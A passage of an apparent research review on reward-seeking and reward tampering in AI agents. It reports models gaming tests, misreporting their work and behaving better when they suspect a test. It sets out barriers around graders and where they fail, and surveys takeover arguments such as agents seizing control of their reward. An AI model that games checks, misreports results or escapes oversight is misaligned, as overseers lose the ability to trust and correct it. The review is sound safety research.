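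Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over three matters of coding style, the gap tended to rise from the early to the late stages, and the late model often followed the grader even against the stated wishes of users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed less, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to anyone its documents mentioned.

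The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. Their documents described agents that couldn't finish a task without secretly breaking a rule. For one copy of the model, the grader rewarded finishing by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. For the other copy, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing by any means. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that its task required it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The two copies behaved similarly early in the training run but differed widely late in the run, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty.

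To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers tested it on models whose dispositions they already partly knew. Redwood Research had trained two models to hack their rewards. In one, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in the other, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the hacking less deeply. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each version sided most strongly with the authority it had learned to flatter.

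This is the best evidence here that training by reward can produce reward-seeking. Both copies come from the same model and have the same habits, but they differ in what they believe about the grader and its rival. Narrow habits don't easily explain why the difference between the copies grew during training. The result makes it hard to treat agents that care about reward as a remote possibility, though it doesn't refute Turner, who allowed that some agents could come to care about it.

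The gap is a limited measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already scored 33, so models seem to vary by degree, and no score marks the point where a model becomes reward-seeking. The o3 results are from before its safety training. The test doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also never gave the models a chance to tamper, so it doesn't show whether a model that writes whatever code its grader likes would also rewrite the grader.

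### The newest models cheat much less

Cheating was common among leading models in mid-2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried it, and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. METR recorded its highest cheating rate yet for a public model in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of the length of task the model could handle was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators treated the cheating.

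By December, some new models cheated far less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.

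The improvement is uneven. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The estimates are also rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact rank means little. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

Gray Swan counts many things as cheating besides tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared disk deleted a large file that another team was using. A low overall rate is therefore a good sign about an agent's general conduct, but only indirect evidence of what it would do with access to its reward. Low rates on a single test also aren't new. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one. Yet Claude Opus 5, from the same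 company, read the leaked tests in nearly a third of its runs when nothing in the instructions discouraged it.

### Less reward-seeking, or better concealment?

A model might cheat less in tests because it is less inclined to cheat, or because it has become better at recognising tests. The second explanation has some support. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, an analyst writing as peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that baited them to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent.

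The comparison supports both explanations. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without any mention of a benchmark. This may be a real improvement, or the model may have recognised the bait without being told. The further drop of 27 points shows that its restraint depended partly on whether it thought its behaviour was being measured. peralice describes the work, done over a couple of days, as very tentative. It covers one sentence in one environment.

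Some cheating had also changed form. On a larger set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs. At first, peralice suspected that the automated graders had flagged honest work by mistake, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. Someone who trusted the summaries would have estimated a lower rate of cheating.

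Developers have a general reason to expect this problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that punishing misbehaviour may teach a reward-seeking model only that the grader now rewards something else. The model would then score better on safety tests while still seeking reward. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) similarly argues that an agent that can recognise safety training could learn to respect safety rules only during that training.

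Some of what earlier tests counted as cheating may have been a reasonable reading of vague instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess after being told that the game would evaluate its ability. A chess program was available on the same computer, and Astra used it in all 20 games. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and Astra used the program in none of five games. If models have become better at guessing what people mean, or test designers have started writing clearer instructions, cheating rates would fall even if the models' aims stayed the same. But confusion doesn't explain everything, because Astra never mentioned the chess program in its final reports on the first 20 games.

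Real improvement and test recognition probably both contribute, but the published rates don't show how much each does. Measuring the grader gap in models like GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would help separate the two. If these models cheat less because they care less about the grader, their gap should be smaller than that of earlier models at the same stage of training. If they have mainly learned to recognise tests, the gap should be as large as before.

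### Models that have never had access

Developers who rely on a barrier can test what their model would do without it by staging a leak, as Roth and colleagues did, and watching the model's first reaction. If the model tampers with the reward mechanism, they know the barrier has been restraining a tendency to tamper, but not whether that tendency comes from habit or an interest in reward.

If a model never tries to tamper during testing, the results can still put an upper limit on how often it would. When an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Anthropic's comparison model made no attempt in 100,000 trials, so its limit is about 3 in 100,000. A model at that limit would still attempt to tamper about 300 times in ten million tasks. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the tasks the model will meet later, and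 that the model didn't behave better in the trials because it recognised a test.

Such a test gives little evidence of how the model would change with continued access. A model that ignores an open reward file today could learn to use it if developers kept training it with the file exposed. Africa and Ting's models learned to inflate their grades within 500 rounds of training.

Other agents can change a model's behaviour too, even without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent copied it. This fits reward-seeking, since an accepted cheat is evidence that cheating is rewarded. But most agents also copied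 a cheat labelled as rejected, which looks more like imitation. A model that behaves well when tested alone may therefore still cheat after seeing another agent do so.

The method of Højmark and colleagues has the advantage of not requiring access to the reward mechanism. Developers can apply it to a model that has spent its whole training behind a barrier, and learn whether the model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader wants. They could also truthfully offer the model control of its reward and see whether it accepts. A model without access may also reveal its interest by trying to get access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI worked together in July 2026 on ways to fool or tamper with a scorer.

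## How can reward computation be secured, and what does each measure leave open?

Developers can secure the reward mechanism by blocking the agent's access to it, or by designing the agent so that it would gain nothing from tampering. Blocking access is ordinary engineering that companies already do. Mathematical arguments support the second approach, but researchers have only worked it out for idealised agents or tried it in small simulations.

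### Keeping the grader on another machine

In the simplest arrangement, the hidden tests and the grader are on a second computer that the agent can't reach. The agent repairs the calendar function in its sandbox and submits the library, and the second computer copies the files and runs the tests. While the separation holds, the agent can't read or edit the tests or overwrite the recorded number. NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme in July 2026 that similarly tests AI models on hidden data in an isolated environment, which makes the data less likely to leak into their training.

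The grader still has to run a program that the agent wrote, so the agent can still influence what the grader observes. Engineers can reduce this influence by treating the library as untrusted. The grader can send a date to a separate process that runs the library, accept only the name of a weekday in return, and do its own check against the correct answer. Printing a false "passed" then has no effect. The agent could still game the tests by hard-coding answers for the dates it expects.

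If grading starts while the agent is still working, the files may change between one test and the next. Developers can prevent this by shutting down the agent and all its processes, then copying the library to a fresh machine for grading. The agent then can't find out which hidden tests failed and use those failures to correct its work. Developers can give it other tests to practise on, but a repair that passes those may still fail the hidden ones.

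### Hardware enclaves

A separate machine protects the grader only as well as its administrators and operating system do. A hardware enclave reduces this dependence. It is an isolated environment inside a computer that, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, protects code and data even if someone has compromised the operating system. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

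1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints. Users compare them with those of the software they approved, and send their data only if everything matches.
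4. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at the end, so even the computer's owner can't read it.

A developer could run the calendar tests in an enclave and accept a reward only from a grader with the right fingerprint. If someone altered the grader before it loaded, its fingerprint wouldn't match.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) announced that they had used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. AVERI needed to keep its test questions from Google, and Google wanted to keep the model's weights from AVERI. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed. The enclave ran code only after both sides had approved it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers,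 then gave Google a confidential report instead of publishing a score. Trask and colleagues reported that the enclave added less than 5 percent to the computation, and that the larger burden was the human work of legal agreements and code review.

The pilot still required a good deal of trust. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, because running the model entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact operating system from its source. AVERI also had to place some trust in the chip makers and in Google, whose own services signed and verified the report of the fingerprints.

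The pilot was also meant to keep a company from seeing test questions, and it did not involve an agent trying to reach its grader. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own sandbox, the fingerprint would stop matching and the run would halt. But the fingerprints they describe are taken as software loads, so detecting later changes would require further checks. An enclave also doesn't reveal whether an input is false.

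### Separating duties among staff

Some hidden tests will be wrong, so engineers have to be able to change them. If one engineer can write, approve and install a change, an agent that misleads that engineer can get its own grader changed. Developers can split these powers so that one person proposes a change to the calendar tests, another approves it, and the system installs nothing without both signatures. The AVERI pilot applied a similar rule between organisations. Whoever launched the enclave could switch it off, but had no other special power over it.

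A second reviewer helps only if they judge independently. Suppose any given engineer has a one in ten chance of believing a misleading note from the agent that a test is faulty. If two engineers each investigate the claim and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both believe it is about one in a hundred. If the second engineer trusts the first instead of investigating, the chance stays near one in ten. Independent checks also slow the correction of tests that really are faulty.

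Reviewers can also come from outside the company. MINT Research describes a proposal by Apollo Research for third parties to examine training environments, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. Internal checks can miss problems. Anthropic reported that its own review for Claude Mythos Preview did not catch every problematic environment before the model was trained on it.

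### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) takes physical isolation about as far as it can go. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave while the door is closed. When the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

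BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It could persuade the operator to leave and change something in the outside world, but by then the operator has already given every reward for that episode. In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to a reward that the agent is maximising.

This works only if the agent believes it, and BoMAI learns its beliefs from experience. If nobody has ever altered its stored rewards, its experience fits equally well with the theory that its reward is the number the operator types and the theory that its reward is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody might change after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues favour the first theory by penalising models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict events within an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells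 of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, for some β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, each extra cell halves the weight. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take extra cells, so the agent comes to prefer models in which the outside world doesn't change until the door opens.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. They also prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles for good on models in which its effects on the outside world can't change its current reward. The proofs rest on three main assumptions:

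- The true environment is among the models the agent considers. This requires so many models that nobody could run the algorithm.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the outside world does matter needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The last assumption takes for granted part of what a barrier is supposed to achieve. The safety result also applies only to the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. One participant in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of the paper, objects that long-run safety is a poor guide if the agent reaches it only by becoming uselessly inefficient.

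The operator is part of the reward mechanism and is in the room with the agent. If the operator asks for a calendar repair, BoMAI has a reason to offer a convincing one, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this a fault that people can find and fix, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the repair. *How BoMAI Might fail*, an online critique, grants that the design adds some safety but points out that the operator could leave the room believing a dangerous argument. The agent might have produced that argument only to get a high reward, with no interest in its effects outside the room.

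One purpose of a box's walls is to stop outside events from changing the reward during an episode, so that an agent that cares only about that reward has no reason to want anything outside. Another objection to boxing overlooks this purpose. The objection is that the box is unnecessary if the agent wants nothing outside it, and has to be strong enough to contain the agent if it does. This does show that the protection a box gives depends heavily on what the agent cares about. BoMAI is defined to maximise reward in the current episode, whereas developers of a trained language model would have to find out what it aims at.

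### Short episodes

The end of any episode limits tampering in a similar way, even without a sealed room. An agent that pursues reward only in the current episode gains nothing from tampering that takes effect after its reward is final. For example, persuading an engineer to delete a calendar test next week would not raise today's score.

Shortening the episode therefore lowers q, the agent's estimate of its chance of tampering successfully. Suppose the agent expects a 2 percent chance per hour of getting past the barrier and a 30 percent chance of completing its task honestly. If it must choose between the two and failed tampering carries no penalty, it tampers when q is above 0.3. In a 20-hour episode, q is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33, so it tampers. In a one-hour episode with the same chance of honest success, q is 0.02, so it works honestly.

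Many useful tasks take longer than an hour, though. Developers can split them and score each part, but then the grader has to judge unfinished work. It may reward an early step that looks promising but makes the final program worse.

An agent that also cares about reward in later episodes can get around the limit. It could spend one episode studying the barrier and leave notes for the next, or try to get a test removed so that future runs benefit. A model might do this if it treated all copies of itself as one agent. Training would discourage these plans only if they reduced the model's reward in the current episode. Developers can make the plans harder to carry out by deleting files and notes between episodes, but the model would still have a reason to try them.

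### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative to the standard agent, which maximises observed reward. The alternative agent, which they trace to 2007 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, scores every plan with the reward function it has when planning. If θ_t is the reward function at time t and S_t is the state of the world, the standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_t) over future steps, while the alternative agent, planning at time k, maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_k).

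Suppose this agent considers deleting a calendar test. The current tests include the one it would delete, and the broken calendar fails that test, so the plan scores 0. The agent can't gain by changing the tests because the changed tests aren't used to judge the plan.

The agent may still have a reason to protect the current tests from its developers. If an engineer plans to correct a faulty test tomorrow, the agent will then work to pass the corrected test, and that work may score worse on the current one. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, an agent that anticipates this avoids the user who would correct its reward function and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version of the agent, which plans as if today's reward function would also govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to prevent the correction or to bring it about. In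 the grid world, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

The result for the second version assumes that the stored reward function affects the world only through the agent's own choices, and that rewards depend on the state of the world rather than on the stored function. Everitt and colleagues caution that these conditions may not fully hold in practice. The design also doesn't prevent false inputs or stop an agent from gaming a flawed test.

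They work through the design on their grid world, not on a large model. The design requires an agent that predicts outcomes and scores them with an explicit reward function. Developers don't usually train language models to work this way, so it isn't clear what the equivalent change to a language model would be. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a related design, in which the agent finds the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then performs it in the real one. One version is meant to let people improve the reward function while suppressing the agent's incentive to manipulate them.

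### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues proposed a training method that separates the action the agent takes from the action that receives feedback. At each step, the agent draws two proposals independently. It carries out one, and a reviewer rates the other. Training then makes the agent more or less likely to propose the rated action again.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to propose editing the calendar code or altering the record of ratings. The reviewer would give the edit 1 and the alteration 0, but carrying out the alteration adds 2 to the recorded rating. If the agent carries out the same proposal that the reviewer rates, the edit gets 1 and the alteration gets 2, so training strengthens tampering. With decoupled approval, the agent carries out the alteration half the time, whichever proposal the reviewer is rating. This adds an average of 1 to both ratings, so the edit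 averages 2 and the alteration 1, and training strengthens the edit.

The arithmetic holds only if tampering raises the ratings of all proposals equally. If it raised only the ratings of proposals to tamper, training could still strengthen those proposals. The agent may also tamper occasionally while it is learning, because the method changes what training strengthens but doesn't block any action.

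The main drawback is that the reviewer has to judge an action that nobody has carried out. A finished calendar repair is easy to test, but the reviewer would have to judge a proposed edit from its likely effects. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in simulated 3D environments where tampering was possible, but not on large language models.

### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed an agent that treats reward as evidence of what its developers value. The agent assumes that an unknown utility function gives the true value of each state of the world, and uses the rewards it observes to learn that function. They prove that, without further changes, such an agent would choose the same actions as one that simply maximises reward, because it would take a falsified reward as evidence that it had reached a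 valuable state.

They therefore restrict the agent to certain actions. For each state s, the agent predicts B(r | s), the probability that it will observe the reward r, and C(r | s), the probability that r is the true value of the state, given its beliefs about u. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities match for every reward in every state it thinks could result.

Suppose the coding agent thinks a library with a broken calendar has a 5 percent chance of deserving a reward of 1. If the agent overwrote the recorded number, it would expect to observe a 1 almost every time. The restriction rules out overwriting because the two predictions, 0.05 and nearly 1, differ. If the agent fixed the calendar instead, both predictions might be 0.95, and the restriction would allow the fix.

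For permitted actions, the agent's objective simplifies to the sum of B(s | a) C(u) u(s) over all states s and utility functions u, where a is the action. The observed reward no longer appears in the objective, so falsifying it can't help the agent. Designers don't have to list each form of tampering they want to forbid.

They do have to supply initial beliefs about u that match the agent's reward predictions whenever the reward is genuine, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. Everitt and Hutter analyse only a single action followed by a single reward. Their paper predates today's large language models, and applying the rule to one would require a way to read both predictions out of the model.

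### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that still maximises reward but is averse to anything new. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, it believes it has little to gain from an untried scheme and a lot to lose.

If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected reward is at most (1 − p) − Lp = 1 − (L + 1)p. The agent hands control to a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted AI, when its expected reward falls to −1 or below. This happens by the time p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2 percent for L = 999.

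The agent treats a moment as risky if a short computer program could pick it out as new. "The first edit to a hidden test" is probably such a moment. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a fixed constant C, if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), the agent never causes E before a mentor has. Each extra bit in K(E) doubles the L required, so a given L protects against simple tampering better than against elaborate tampering.

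The agent also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor. To do so, it lets a mentor take over at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000.

The safety result depends on the mentors' behavior, because the guarantee no longer covers tampering with the tests once a mentor has done it. The agent also avoids useful novelty, including results that none of its mentors could achieve, and it might build a successor without the same restraint. No computer can run the exact algorithm, and the paper reports no experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that developers might approximate it by adapting existing machine-learning techniques.

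### Comparing the measures

Developers of coding agents can already use separate machines, delayed grading, enclaves and divided duties, and can combine them with shorter episodes where the task allows. The first four leave the incentive to tamper in place, so they have to keep the agent's chance of tampering successfully low. The designs that change the agent's incentives would depend less on keeping that chance low, but none of the work described here demonstrates one for large language models.

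| Measure | What it closes | Cost to usefulness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests on a separate machine | Access to the grader and recorded number | No detailed feedback from the hidden tests | The submitted work and the staff |
| Grading after the agent stops | Changes by the agent during grading | No corrections in response to grading | Whatever the submitted program does when it runs |
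| Hardware enclave | Unnoticed changes to the grader before it loads | Code review, legal work and some extra computation | False inputs, bad tests, and trust in chip makers and uninspected code |
| Separation of duties | Changes that depend on misleading one person | Slower correction of faulty tests | Reviewers who rely on the same bad information |
| Sealed room | Effects through the outside world during an episode | No outside access, and usually an operator in the room | Influence on the operator |
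| Short episodes | Tampering that pays off only after grading | Poor fit with long tasks | Fast tampering, and agents that value later rewards |
| Current reward function | The gain from changing the grader | Needs an agent that plans with an explicit reward function | False inputs and flaws in the current grader |
| Decoupled approval | The training advantage of inflating all ratings | Reviewers must judge actions that nobody has carried out | Tampering that favours particular ratings, and reviewers' mistakes |
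| Value reinforcement learning | The gain from falsifying the reward | Needs suitable initial beliefs about what developers value | Errors in those beliefs |
| Golden Handcuffs | Simple kinds of tampering that no mentor has tried | Blocks some useful novelty | Elaborate tampering, unsafe mentors and successor agents |

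## Does growing capability make access to the reward mechanism inevitable?

Several researchers argue that a reward-seeking agent's chance of getting past a barrier can't stay low forever, because agents keep getting more capable. Access is inevitable only if future agents both want to reach the mechanism and are able to. Most of the arguments support one of these conditions better than the other.

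### An agent that investigates its own reward

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that plans far ahead and has to learn from experience what earns it reward. The coding agent, for instance, might notice that it gets a 1 whenever the calendar works. This fits equally well with the hypothesis that working software produces the reward and the hypothesis that the reward is whatever number is in the record, since the record has always shown a 1 when the calendar worked. The agent can't learn which is right by doing more honest work, but it can by leaving the calendar broken, writing a 1 into the record and seeing what reward it gets.

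Suppose the agent expects to do 10,000 tasks, cares about its total reward and averages 0.7 per task by working honestly. If reward depends on working software, the agent loses 0.7 by running the experiment. If reward depends on the record, it gains 0.3 on this task and on each of the other 9,999, or about 3,000 in all. Provided the agent can write to the record and faces no penalty, the experiment is worth trying if it thinks the chance that reward depends on the record is more than about 1 in 4,300. For an agent that cared about only one task, the chance would have to be above 70 percent by its own estimate.

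The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in the follow-up essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table paraphrases these assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from | It earns high rewards without aiming at reward |
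| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally | Its designers make it very cautious, or keep it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal | It has only ever seen a toy world, such as a chessboard |
| The experiment is possible and costs little | It cares only about a short period |
| If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough options can probably do it | It works in a sealed room, like BoMAI |
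| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one whenever winning is possible | Nobody ever builds an agent that advanced |

An agent that meets all six conditions runs the experiment, learns that the record is what counts, and tries to control the record permanently. Capping the reward doesn't prevent this. Suppose the agent already gets the maximum of 1 at every step, but there is a 1 percent chance that people will retake the record and set its rewards to 0. Cutting that chance to 0.1 percent raises its expected reward, and cutting it to 0.01 percent raises the expected reward further. If expected reward is its only goal, the agent can always benefit from more guards, spare computers and power stations to reduce the risk. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result: a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy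 and leave them none for growing food.

A barrier is meant to make the experiment impossible or difficult. Cohen doubts that people could rule out every easy experiment, and thinks that anyone who claims to have done so should have to prove it. That demand is reasonable when the agent is far more capable than its developers, but less persuasive when the agent has only a few hours in a well-built sandbox.

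Turner's argument that agents need not aim at reward challenges the first assumption. Cohen replies with the example of an agent repeatedly placed in unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To play well, it has to work out what earns points and then do that, which Cohen considers the same as deliberately pursuing reward. Cohen argues that the agent, having found that this works in games, would try it elsewhere. But a player can study a game's scoring to win and still have no wish to edit the score file. The example shows that a capable agent must understand its reward, but leaves open whether it would want reward obtained by cheating. Stronger support for Cohen comes from experimental work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that o3's behaviour depended more on its grader's supposed preferences as training went on.

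Critics also point out that most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own brains' reward systems. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because they are born with many desires. Today's language models aren't pure reinforcement learners either, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they receive any reward. Cohen's answer also weakens the case for applying the paper to them.

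Everitt and colleagues instead analyse designs that remove the agent's incentive to tamper. Cohen objects that an agent judging plans by its current reward function would build other agents to feed that function false inputs. Cohen adds that Everitt and colleagues' remedy for false inputs would require designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand.

Even Cohen doesn't present the outcome as inevitable. Using deliberately optimistic figures, Cohen's essay puts humanity's chance of surviving very advanced AI at up to 61 percent. Most of that is the chance that governments or a small group prevent anyone from building the dangerous kind, and only 10 percentage points come from the possibility that the paper's assumptions reliably fail.

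### When taking control pays better than cooperating

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra reached a similar conclusion by following one imaginary model through training and release. Cotra assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training on human feedback across many tasks is enough to produce models that can do frontier research, and that the companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra argues that if all three hold, AI is more likely than not to take control from humanity.

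In the story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. As long as Magma can check Alex's work, Alex gets the most reward by appearing safe and helpful, and by deceiving its evaluators when that gets more reward. Magma then releases a huge number of copies to do research and keeps training them. Its staff soon understand so little of the work that they can judge only crude results, such as profits.

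Magma can't give Alex the maximum reward all the time, because training works only if better results earn more. An agent with permanent control of its rewards could give itself the maximum forever. If cooperation earns an average of 0.8 and a failed takeover earns 0, Alex should attempt a takeover once it puts its chance of success above 80 percent. Magma might catch an early attempt and punish it, but Cotra expects this to teach Alex to wait for better odds. In the formula used earlier, a penalty of 9 for failure raises the threshold from 80 to 98 percent.

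The best reply, which Cotra accepts, is that the conclusion depends on choices people can make differently. Racing and weak precautions are two of the analysis's starting assumptions, and Cotra explicitly doesn't claim that takeover is extremely hard to avoid. The calculation also depends on Alex caring about rewards long after its current episode. Cotra thinks Alex would probably seek control whatever its goals, since almost any goal is easier to pursue without human interference. If so, Alex would want much more than the reward mechanism, and guarding it would address only part of the problem.

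Alex Mallen's 2026 version of the argument, written for Redwood Research, considers a fitness-seeker that wants only a high score on its current task, which people could easily grant. Mallen still expects such agents to take control if they become capable enough, because at some point this becomes the most reliable way to get what they want. Mallen calls this outcome enforcement. Suppose people would grant the high score 99.9 percent of the time. An agent with a 60 percent chance of seizing control does better by cooperating, but one with a 99.99 percent chance does better by seizing it.

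The weakest step in the argument is from a single agent to a takeover. Agents that each want reward for a different episode have no common goal, and one would readily report another for a reward. Mallen thinks they would probably find a way to work together if they had to, but describes the whole analysis as speculative. Mallen also expects developers to notice early fitness-seekers, which can't wait for a perfect opportunity, though a company in a race might carry on regardless.

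Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests making such agents averse to gambling with resources. Such an agent would take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. People could then pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a probable modest payment to an unlikely victory. This works while rebellion is the riskier option. If the agent became almost certain of winning and doubted that people would keep paying, its risk aversion would favour rebellion. Risk aversion therefore raises the level of capability at which outcome enforcement begins, but may not prevent it.

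### Rewards for what a grader can see

Steven Byrnes's argument is about how an agent might come to want an opening in the first place. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), a reward is "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and what happens in the world. Almost all rewards used to train language models are of this kind. Byrnes reasons as follows:

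1. A punishment for lying looks the same to the agent as a punishment for getting caught lying.
2. No grader catches every violation.
3. Training therefore rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" more consistently than "follow the rules".
4. A sufficiently capable agent will learn to look for chances to break the rules unnoticed.

Suppose a grader catches 95 of every 100 violations. The agent loses 1 point of reward for each caught violation and gains an extra 0.3 for each unnoticed one. An agent that breaks rules at random loses 0.935 points per violation on average, so training discourages random violations. An agent that can recognise the five cases the grader misses, and breaks the rules only in those, gains 0.3 each time. Better detection leaves fewer such cases, but as long as some remain, training still rewards the ability to recognise them.

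Developers could set traps, such as a fake opening in the sandbox, and punish agents that use them. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts they would remove the desire to break out. A prisoner who has been caught escaping several times still wants to escape, and has learned which methods fail. Byrnes also doesn't expect agents to prefer "follow the rules" because it is simpler than a rule with exceptions. An AI that plays Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue, so a more capable agent could surely learn an exception for rules nobody is enforcing.

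Byrnes mainly has in mind future AI that learns the way human brains do, and extends the argument to language models only if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning. Byrnes also says that the argument concerns what an agent would do with an opportunity to access the reward mechanism, and does not try to show that such an opportunity will arise.

A barrier that works should make the agent somewhat less likely to learn to tamper, because tampering never earns a reward. But the agent may still have earned rewards for gaming its tasks, and what it learned could carry over to tampering, as milder kinds of cheating occasionally did in Anthropic's experiment.

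### Useful agents get more access

An agent might not have to break into the reward mechanism. Companies want agents that do valuable work, which requires tools, time and access to code. Some of those tools and some of that code belong to the reward mechanism or connect to it. If companies keep expanding access to make agents more useful, they will eventually give them the access that a barrier was supposed to deny.

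Agents can already work on long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already put the growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which METR's November figure does not yet show.

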